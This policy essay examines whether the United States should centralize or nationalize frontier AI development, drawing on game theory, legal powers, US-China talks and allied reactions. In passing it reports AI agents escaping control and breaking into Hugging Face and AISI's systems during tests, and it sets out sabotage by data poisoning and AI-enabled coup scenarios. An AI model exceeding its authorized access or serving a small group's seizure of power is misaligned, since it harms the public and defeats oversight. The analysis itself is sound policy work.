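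That difference is small, and it concerns wealth more than power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and others carry one. If founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. His model is practical in that it starts from existing companies. But a government that briefly barred foreigners from even using two of Anthropic's models seems unlikely to let foreign states switch off American data centres.

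Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb other frontier projects. Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and contribute what America lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield also thinks China would worry less about a surprise US attack, because Washington could hardly plan one in secret with so many partners involved.

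| Who runs the project | Best of the three at | Second at | Worst at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, preventing misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| One national government | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, preventing misuse |
| The United States with allies and companies | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, preventing misuse | Security | Feasibility |

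Belfield's rankings rest on his judgement, not measurement. Several depend on allies being able to restrain Washington, but he expects the US government to make the final decisions, while allies give advice and can leave if they object. Leaving would be a weak threat for a country that relies on American troops. *An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, goes further and drafts a treaty for a project run by several governments. Forethought describes the piece as work in progress.

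### The Genesis Mission

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, leads the effort and must combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. Its researchers will use this platform to work on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and critical materials. The Department of Energy (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

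The government sets the goals and will own the scientific models it trains. But the order gives it no control over the frontier models of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose help it seeks through ordinary research agreements. Trump also made the main deadlines for results subject to funding from Congress. The mission is therefore a large science programme that uses AI, well short of the project Aschenbrenner predicts.

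It could still make such a project easier to start. The department must write standard contracts for sharing models, vet outside users and set security rules for companies that work on the platform. A later president who wanted to centralize AI development would find some of the administrative work already done.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and collect information about industry. Biden used this last power in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests.

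The Act might have its greatest effect on computing power. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 advanced chips and the government places a compulsory order for the use of 90,000. A developer that planned to rent 50,000 could no longer train its next model there. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that orders like this could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project, even without nationalization. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market.

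The government's power to compel a developer to change its model is more doubtful. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can normally reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model and that only the contract would change. That reply is reasonable for a restriction that exists only in the contract, but not for a refusal trained into the model. Hegseth chose the supply-chain risk designation instead, so no judge had to decide whether the exceptions applied.

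The Act has two other gaps that matter for a centralized project. Its compulsory contracts do not cover employment, so the president could order a company to do the work but could not make its researchers stay. The 1950 version also included a general power to seize property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. Belfield similarly describes the Act as a way of putting government orders first, not of running companies.

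### Paying for what the state takes

A president who wants to seize an AI company needs legal authority. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. A 1948 law still in force lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. But the law covers orders for "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that an AI model is either.

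Even when the government has the authority to take private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", which normally means market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably have to pay for model weights even if it only took a copy. The company would still have its model, but it may lose the advantage of being the only one to have it.

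Belfield thinks buying the leading companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars. The government could not easily lower the price by threatening them first, because courts disregard any fall in value caused by the planned seizure itself.

The government's duty to pay for property it seizes is a weaker protection in an emergency than it seems. If Congress has authorized the seizure, the government can usually take the property at once and argue about the price later. The owner may wait years for the money and does not get the company back by winning the case.

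Regulation is much cheaper for the state than ownership. If a new rule delays a model by a month and costs its developer $1 billion, the government will normally owe nothing, because courts treat a regulation as a taking only in fairly extreme cases. This gives officials a strong reason to prefer control to ownership and is one of the best arguments for expecting soft nationalization.

### Can only the state protect model weights?

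AI companies have a serious security problem. A 2024 RAND report defined five levels of security for model weights. The third would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable foreign states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third level, though some may have improved since. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND also found that companies might be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

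*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all American frontier companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or hackers inside them. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. A spy who can read a company's internal messages also may not have access to its model weights.

Governments can detect and deter espionage in ways that companies can't. A company might notice that an engineer is copying files at night, but only an intelligence service is likely to learn that he met a Chinese officer on holiday. The government can also arrest him or threaten Beijing with retaliation.

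However, much of the work of protecting a model from theft is ordinary engineering that a developer can do without the government. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If its developer limits the data leaving a server to one megabyte a second, copying the model out takes about 23 days, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. A thief might compress the file or walk out with a disk, so the developer must also control who can reach the machines.

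State ownership doesn't guarantee security either. Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on bomb designs from inside the Manhattan Project. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that companies cannot handle Chinese espionage alone, but it also notes that Chinese hackers have broken into the State Department. It proposes the modest remedy of having agencies warn developers about threats and publish security guidelines, with one agency in charge of helping the industry. Memorandum 11 already offers willing companies some of this help.

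Aschenbrenner would reply that advice is not enough. He thinks real security requires constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed rooms, limits on leaving the job and government protection of data centres. A company that imposed all this on its own would lose staff to its competitors. But the government could impose most of it on every frontier company at once, much as it does on defence contractors. Whoever imposes these measures, stricter vetting would exclude many foreign researchers, and sealed rooms would slow down work.

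Companies probably need the state's help against the best foreign spies, but the state can provide it without owning the weights. The benefit of this protection also depends on how long a secret stays valuable. If open-weight models match a stolen model's abilities within four to seven months, as AISI's tests in 2026 suggest for hacking, preventing the theft gains about that much time. Unreleased models are most worth guarding, because competitors have had the least chance to copy them.

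### Would one project be safer than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this question in detail and finds the answer very unclear. Its best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

The first argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing between American companies. Suppose three American companies are a month apart and the best Chinese developer is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops to fix a safety problem, an American competitor will catch up in a month, but if the three merge, they can stop for almost six months before the Chinese developer catches up.

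But a law that made all three companies stop together would gain the same six months, so the argument for merging depends on whether such a law would work. Forethought thinks the government could probably regulate the worst effects of racing between companies, although it admits that good regulation is hard. Aschenbrenner expects a period when the situation changes every week and regulators can't keep up. The record of 2026 gives little support to either position, because Washington has no binding safety rules to enforce on frontier developers and no experience of running a frontier project.

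A merger also might not preserve the six-month lead. Pooling chips should speed up American work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond by merging its own companies or trying harder to steal American technology. Stopping a project that Congress had funded to beat China might also be politically difficult, however large its lead.

Competition can also make companies safer by giving them reason to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Outsiders help too. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first made the July attack public, and METR later investigated it independently. A classified project could have kept such an investigation secret. Government control would not have ruled out the accident, since Britain's AISI also lost control of agents during a test.

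For theft, a simple calculation favours one project, at least at first. If four companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights,

chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.9^4 = 34%

A single project would be more secure than the four companies together if its chance of theft were below 34%, and government protection might lower that chance to 5%. But stealing from the fourth-best company would do less damage than stealing from a project that holds everything. A single project would also attract more spies, and a big enough one could have more employees to bribe than the four companies combined. Forethought thinks centralization is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to.

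The case for such a project depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and accepts that a higher estimate could outweigh its worries about concentrated power. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might reasonably accept a dangerous concentration of power in return for a better chance to stop in time, though this would help only if the project did stop.

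Forethought also suggests a compromise in which a central body would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests. It would then have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would end racing in the most dangerous stage while preserving some competition. But the central body would always have the best model, and could stop sharing.

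On safety alone, a single project would be better than several if it had a large lead, a real power to pause and outside scrutiny. A badly run project could easily be worse than several well-regulated companies. Forethought thinks the quality of the arrangements matters more than the number of projects, and no evidence since 2024 contradicts that.

### Is the Manhattan Project a good comparison?

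| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public, most of Congress and the vice president | Companies sell their models openly but guard their weights and methods |
| Cost | About $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion today | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, mostly private |
| Talent | About 130,000 workers at its peak, under wartime discipline | Researchers with high salaries and shares, who are free to leave |
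| Commercial use | None during the war | Central to the companies' business |

Secrecy is the biggest practical difference from the Manhattan Project. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. No one could hide a similar project in AI, because customers would notice if the leading companies stopped releasing models, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to conceal. The government could keep the newest methods secret, but not the project's existence or its general aim.

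Cost is another argument against a government project. The state had to pay for the atomic bomb in 1942 because no investor would have, whereas private investors already fund frontier AI because they expect to profit from it. A takeover would put that funding at risk just when the project needed more. Belfield notes that technology companies made up about a third of the value of the main American share index in 2024, and he doubts that any government would want to cause a crash.

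The Manhattan Project could gather scientists in the desert partly because the country was at war and many of them feared a German bomb. Without a war, some AI researchers might refuse to work for the military, and others would resent losing shares worth millions. The project Aschenbrenner describes would need only a few hundred core researchers, which makes recruitment easier but each resignation more damaging.

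The comparison does support him on one point, which is that governments can be slow for years and then act quickly. Enrico Fermi, whose research helped make the bomb possible, at first received only $6,000 from the American government, and waited months for it. The full programme began in December 1941, more than two years after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger. Washington's reluctance in 2026 to take over AI is therefore weak evidence about what it would do after a disaster.

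Most technologies that armies depend on were developed without a Manhattan Project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the example of electricity, which every tank factory needs. Private companies developed it, and the armed forces remained customers. Frontier AI is unlike electricity because a stolen copy could be dangerous in itself, and unlike the bomb because millions of people already use it. The B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project, may be a better model. The government set the requirements and paid for the work, and Boeing designed the aircraft. Boeing later used what it had learned from its military bombers to build passenger jets.

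## Does treating AI as a security matter provoke the race it is meant to win?

An American project to beat China in AI might persuade China to start one of its own. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state acts to make itself safer, a rival feels less safe and responds in kind, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted to attack.

For example, the NSA might train agents to find flaws in American power grids so that the operators can repair them. Beijing learns of the agents but can't tell what they are for. They could find flaws in Chinese grids just as easily, so China builds its own. American officials then cite the Chinese agents as proof that they were right to worry. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the tools for each look alike. With hacking agents, the tools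 clearly look alike, and attack may currently be easier too.

If a rival would have built the agents anyway, American restraint would only leave the United States weaker. Much therefore depends on how much American policy influences China's choices.

### A two-country game

The invented payoffs below illustrate the choice. Each country either races to build the most powerful AI or holds back, and the first number in each cell is country A's payoff.

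| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

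Suppose both governments come to believe that winning alone would be dangerous, because the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war. The payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, and to race only if B races. Mutual restraint has become stable, but mutual racing is still stable too, so each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p,

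payoff from holding back = 3p

payoff from racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

and A should hold back when p is above 50%. The threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If that payoff were −8 instead of 0, because the rival would then dominate, A would have to be more than 90% sure of B.

Security language affects this game mainly by changing p. A Chinese official who keeps hearing that America must win will probably expect less restraint from Washington, even though the speeches don't change what a model can do.

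### The self-fulfilling charge

Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, from March 2025, applies a similar idea to politics inside the United States. He complained that people in AI policy had stopped asking whether security agencies should take charge of AI and were asking only how. He argued that once leading companies and think tanks predict this will happen, others rewrite their proposals to fit, and money and draft policies follow until the prediction comes true. He joked that somebody should quickly rename the safety institute. Britain had just renamed its own, and the United States renamed its institute that June.

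In Leicht's view, many of the people making the prediction could gain from it. Established developers would get government ties that a start-up could not match, and defence contractors would get steady work. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to regulate a strategic weapon than a commercial product. These possible gains don't make the prediction false, and Leicht acknowledged that some of the people making it were sincerely worried.

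Aschenbrenner presents a government project as a forecast, but his critics think that calling AI a contest America must win makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. His essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to everyone.

These critics rely on Nathan Sears, whose 2023 study *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* examined ten attempts to treat something as a threat to all humanity, from atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. The attempts tended to fail when great powers put their own nation's survival first. Protecting humanity usually requires states to accept limits on themselves, but a government protecting its nation wants better weapons and more secrecy. After 1945, for instance, the great powers discussed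 international control of atomic energy and then built their own bombs.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) gives an example of how a rational government could make the same choice about AI. In it, the US is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, ending in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If it considers dominance less than half as bad as extinction, and expects China to keep control of its AI, it will stop.

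Sears's cases do not show that the framing caused the failures. Efforts to protect the ozone layer largely succeeded, but the chemicals that damaged it offered no military advantage. Governments might have kept atomic bombs for their military advantage, however anyone described the danger. The ban on biological weapons, another partial success, is an awkward example because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. The treaty against spreading nuclear weapons worked better, but it also suited the countries that already had them. Appeals to humanity seem to work best when they match the interests of powerful states.

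Defenders of the security framing reply, largely correctly, that the rivalry and AI's military value exist whatever anyone says. Mythos could take over a simulated company network however people described AI, and Chinese state hackers apparently would have used Claude without Aschenbrenner's encouragement. But governments still have a good deal of choice in how they respond, as the history of the internet shows.

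Leicht's view had changed by 2026. In his 2025 essay he called government control a choice that a coalition of free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety advocates could still resist, although he thought an outside shock might bring it about. In *Locked Down* he expected control to build up with each scare, mainly because the models were dangerous. This weakens the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy, since a jump in hacking ability alarmed officials more than two years of predictions did. In both essays he worried that control would be hard to reverse.

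### Are the reasons for racing also reasons not to race?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

If an American superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China has reason to attack the project before it is finished. It might use hackers or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Washington could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. But the case for racing assumes that China understands the stakes, and China would probably notice the huge data centres the project needs. China would expect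 to win only if the race were close, and America might lose a close race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Its abilities would have to grow very fast to give a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But control is hardest when abilities grow fast, and racing leaves less time for safety work. Even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever ran it enormous power within their own country.

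Katzke and Futerman conclude that the second table above is the right kind of model. Their own payoff table seems to have two numbers swapped. It gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to a country that races alone, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If those numbers are switched, the table fits their description, and a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

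Such a low threshold supports their claim that inspections need not be perfect. But it depends on holding back alone being only slightly worse than a race, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the winner could dominate everyone. They could reply that a race would be nearly as disastrous as losing it. If holding back alone is worth −8, as in the earlier example, and a mutual race is worth −7, the threshold falls from 90% back to 50%. So a government that fears defeat far more than war will want much better inspections than one that fears both about equally.

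Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI, because it would need the largest data centres. That seems optimistic, since companies already use very large data centres to train their most capable models, which they sell to the public. An inspector might therefore see little difference between a superintelligence project and next year's commercial product. The two grant that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

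Their argument is strongest against people like Aschenbrenner, who expect a decisive advantage. It is much weaker against an official who wants better hacking agents than China's for the next year or two. They also accept that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

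### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company with defence contracts. The paper considers a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites could easily see the site, many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, and China would not simply wait for the result.

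"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then have an insider corrupt the training data, or have hackers covertly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could still get in.

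This threat changes two payoffs in the second table. It makes racing alone worth less, because the rival will wreck the project, and holding back alone less dangerous, because a state can still stop its rival. If the payoff for holding back alone rises above 1, restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does. Neither side then has to trust the other, which is an advantage over a treaty without inspections. This also complicates Sears's contrast, since here a concern for national survival produces restraint.

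Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, but want states to work to keep it stable. They suggest putting data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also suggest that inspectors, perhaps AI systems that reveal only whether a site is complying, could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

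One objection is that if frontier projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Washington has good reasons for offering companies better security for model weights and data centres, but it would move the world in that direction.

Secrecy causes another problem. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is willing and able to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say so, but they also recommend sabotage that looks like an ordinary software fault. A developer whose training run fails for no clear reason may start again, or it may blame a rival that did nothing. Such mistaken blame is easier to imagine now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might well have mistaken the accident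 for the first stage of a sabotage campaign.

The trigger for an attack is also vague, since a rival may attack any project it considers an unacceptable risk. A nervous government could have treated OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra as grounds for sabotage, while another might wait for something much closer to superintelligence. Leicht objects to the whole approach because it presupposes that security agencies will run AI policy, an outcome he wanted people to question.

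### Chinese policy

China's interest in AI did not depend on the United States treating it as a security matter. China created a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Washington imposed its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, so the Chinese effort cannot be simply a response to them, although they may have sped it up.

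The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation of an American Manhattan Project for AI does not appear to have prompted China to start a similar project immediately. In early 2025, months after the recommendation, Leicht saw no sign that the Chinese Communist Party was running AI companies the way it runs its main military contractors. The Party seemed to treat them more like carmakers. Leicht could have missed secret programmes, and a response might take years.

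Chips provide better evidence of a reaction. By November 2026, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but were ordering few of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump making the causal claim himself, saying of chips for China that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

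China may be refusing H200s because American controls convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American chips, which would be a textbook security dilemma. But it may also be protecting its own chip industry, which it wanted to build anyway. Each government can still cite the other's latest step to justify its own. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, and the Commerce Department has restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

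### The US-China dialogue

Even so, the two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to talk regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "SI" and China calls it "AI".

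On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned them to have no illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

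Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Xi's published remarks are broader. He told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The understanding seems wider than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is also much vaguer, since an officer could satisfy it either by approving every strike or by approving a month-long campaign once.

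The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without explaining what they would be. This was a change from September, when he had said he was reluctant to add any. Yet at the same Asia-Pacific summit he had also opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who both handle economic policy, lead the dialogue.

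The talks began within months of the June directives, which suggests that treating AI as a security matter does not rule out cooperation. They are much weaker evidence that the race is slowing, because neither side has agreed to build less, and a promise without inspections should raise a cautious government's estimate of p only slightly. The incident channel may prove more valuable than the promises. If an American agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, a quick, credible warning could stop Beijing from treating the accident as an act of war.

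The talks may also have gone better because economic officials led them instead of generals. The talks therefore don't refute the critics who fear what happens when security agencies take over.

### How allies responded

When the Commerce Department's June letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allies lost access to both models overnight. RUSI expects such episodes to strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Around then, the European Commission announced measures to support European software and computing. A British group including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock also said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". European leaders met Trump and AI executives at a G7 summit soon after the letter, but the meeting did not settle the question of access.

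Given the timing, the letter probably did not cause much of this. Germany announced its own AI security institute on 8 June, four days before Lutnick signed the letter. Chile's president had presented a Latin American AI model in February. In 2025, after Trump's tariffs, Microsoft had promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The June cut-off probably reinforced existing distrust.

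Allies also have a strong reason to keep buying American models. The day after the German announcement, Grimm wrote in *Getting frontier access* that Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs fourteen times as much. A combined $3 billion a year to Mistral from three large European governments would equal only about 6% of Anthropic's revenue. Grimm thinks European security agencies should run American models on isolated computers in their own countries. He compares this to Britain's Trident nuclear missiles, which Britain controls but needs American help to maintain. A copy already installed in Berlin could have kept working through the June shutdown, although a longer shutdown would have left it out of date.

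Countries with less money may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Relying on these models would give China influence that American officials meant to deny it, though it wouldn't start an arms race between the US and Singapore.

Commercial interests can also pull an ally away from Washington, as in the Netherlands. In November its foreign minister joined his Chinese counterpart in supporting both international rules on military AI and continued talks on export controls. Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he also opposed an American bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes those machines, so it would have reason to resist the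 bill even if Anthropic's models had never gone offline.

### What would show that Washington caused a response?

A Chinese programme that began after an American one might have begun anyway. The best evidence that the American programme prompted it would be records of how Chinese leaders made the decision, particularly if officials had rejected a programme before an American announcement and approved it afterwards. Public speeches are much less reliable, because officials can blame Washington to justify spending they already wanted.

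Without such records, researchers could compare technologies that the United States restricted with similar ones that it left alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese state funding for chips and for batteries each grew by 20% a year before Washington restricted chips, and that afterwards chip funding grew by 50% a year and battery funding by 30%. The change in batteries suggests that 10 points of the 30-point increase in chip funding growth would have happened anyway, and that the controls caused about 20. That estimate would be too high if Beijing had funded chips partly with money it had planned to spend on batteries.

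The effect of security language is harder to isolate, because governments usually pair it with tough action. The Genesis Mission is a useful exception, because it is mainly a science programme but Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project. If Chinese planners responded with a centralized military project, and cited the comparison in their documents more than the mission's actual work, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that security language provokes a race.

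## Who checks the government when AI policy moves into security agencies?

Moving American AI policy into security agencies would shift power within the country, even if the policy provoked no foreign rival. The agencies have good reasons to be involved, but they do much of their work in secret, and outsiders usually learn of their mistakes late.

### What security agencies do better

Suppose researchers find a jailbreak that makes a model write attacks on hospital software. The developer can measure how often the jailbreak works, but only an intelligence service is likely to know that foreign spies are already using it. The NSA also has some of the government's best cyber experts, according to Horizon. Some tests need secure buildings and staff with clearances. The Energy Department's laboratories have both, and they were the first places to run frontier models in classified settings.

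The government also has public authority that companies lack, including the power to make arrests, and it answers to voters. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that only the federal government can be trusted with the most serious security work on AI, and that it should start building expertise now because doing so takes more than a few months. But he wants much of that expertise in CAISI, a civilian body. The agencies' advantages are good reasons for them to share intelligence and help with tests, but weaker reasons for one agency to set the threshold, judge the model and keep the results to itself.

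### Secrecy

When the NSA designates a model as covered, neither the company that made it nor outside researchers can check whether the classified benchmark measured the right thing. The public knows that AISI made a mistake setting up its Zero Energy range because AISI disclosed it. A classified test could contain a similar mistake for years. Voters can't even tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

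The NSA's bulk collection of phone records shows how long secrecy can protect a bad decision. For years the agency gathered records of Americans' calls with the approval of a court that met in private. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. That June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the phone programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it, and Congress ended bulk collection the same year. Judges and some members of Congress had known about the programme all along, so supervision by insiders wasn't enough.

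The government has good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because publishing them would teach attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But it could still let a developer contest the result. In some terrorism trials, defence lawyers with security clearances can read secret evidence, and a developer's lawyers could do the same. Voters would need public information, such as a yearly count of the models the government had reviewed and delayed.

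### Competence, and who should run the tests

The June order put the NSA, not CAISI, in charge of deciding which models are covered, although CAISI already had a mandate to lead tests of dangerous capabilities. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations. They may be right, but they also have a stake in the choice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that CAISI has no legal power to regulate. Developers therefore have less to fear from it.

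There is little public evidence on staffing, and most of it is discouraging. CISA has shrunk by about a third, and the Office of the National Cyber Director has only a few dozen people and recently lost some who worked on AI. The NSA doesn't publish its headcount. In 2024 Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million, while a June 2026 draft bill would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

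The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would make CAISI's tests mandatory before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests overran a deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted six models a year and a team of testers needed a month per model, each team could test 12 of the 30 models a year. CAISI would then need at least three teams, and more if several companies released models in the same month.

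The NSA's expertise is deep but narrow, and the Energy Department's laboratories have far more expertise in biology. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a flaw that a model finds in foreign software may be more useful to its spies if nobody fixes it. The agency is also not always good at guarding dangerous tools. In 2016 and 2017, an unknown group published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

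The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, so the government doesn't have to choose between them. CAISI could develop the methods and run most tests, while the NSA supplied intelligence and handled the classified ones. Leicht wants civilian agencies involved for a political reason as well, since Congress can supervise them more easily. He is encouraged by CAISI, which seemed likely to close before officials decided they needed it. Dividing the work this way is the best answer on present evidence, but only if Congress funds the civilian share.

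### Fewer people who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that capable agents could remove one of the oldest checks on power, a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can seize power alone. Soldiers have to follow the orders and officials have to run the ministries, so enough refusals can stop a coup.
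2. Sufficiently capable AI could do this work instead, from flying drones to watching opponents and administering a country.
3. Whoever controls how the AI is trained and used can make it loyal to himself.
4. A small group could then take power without persuading many other people to help.

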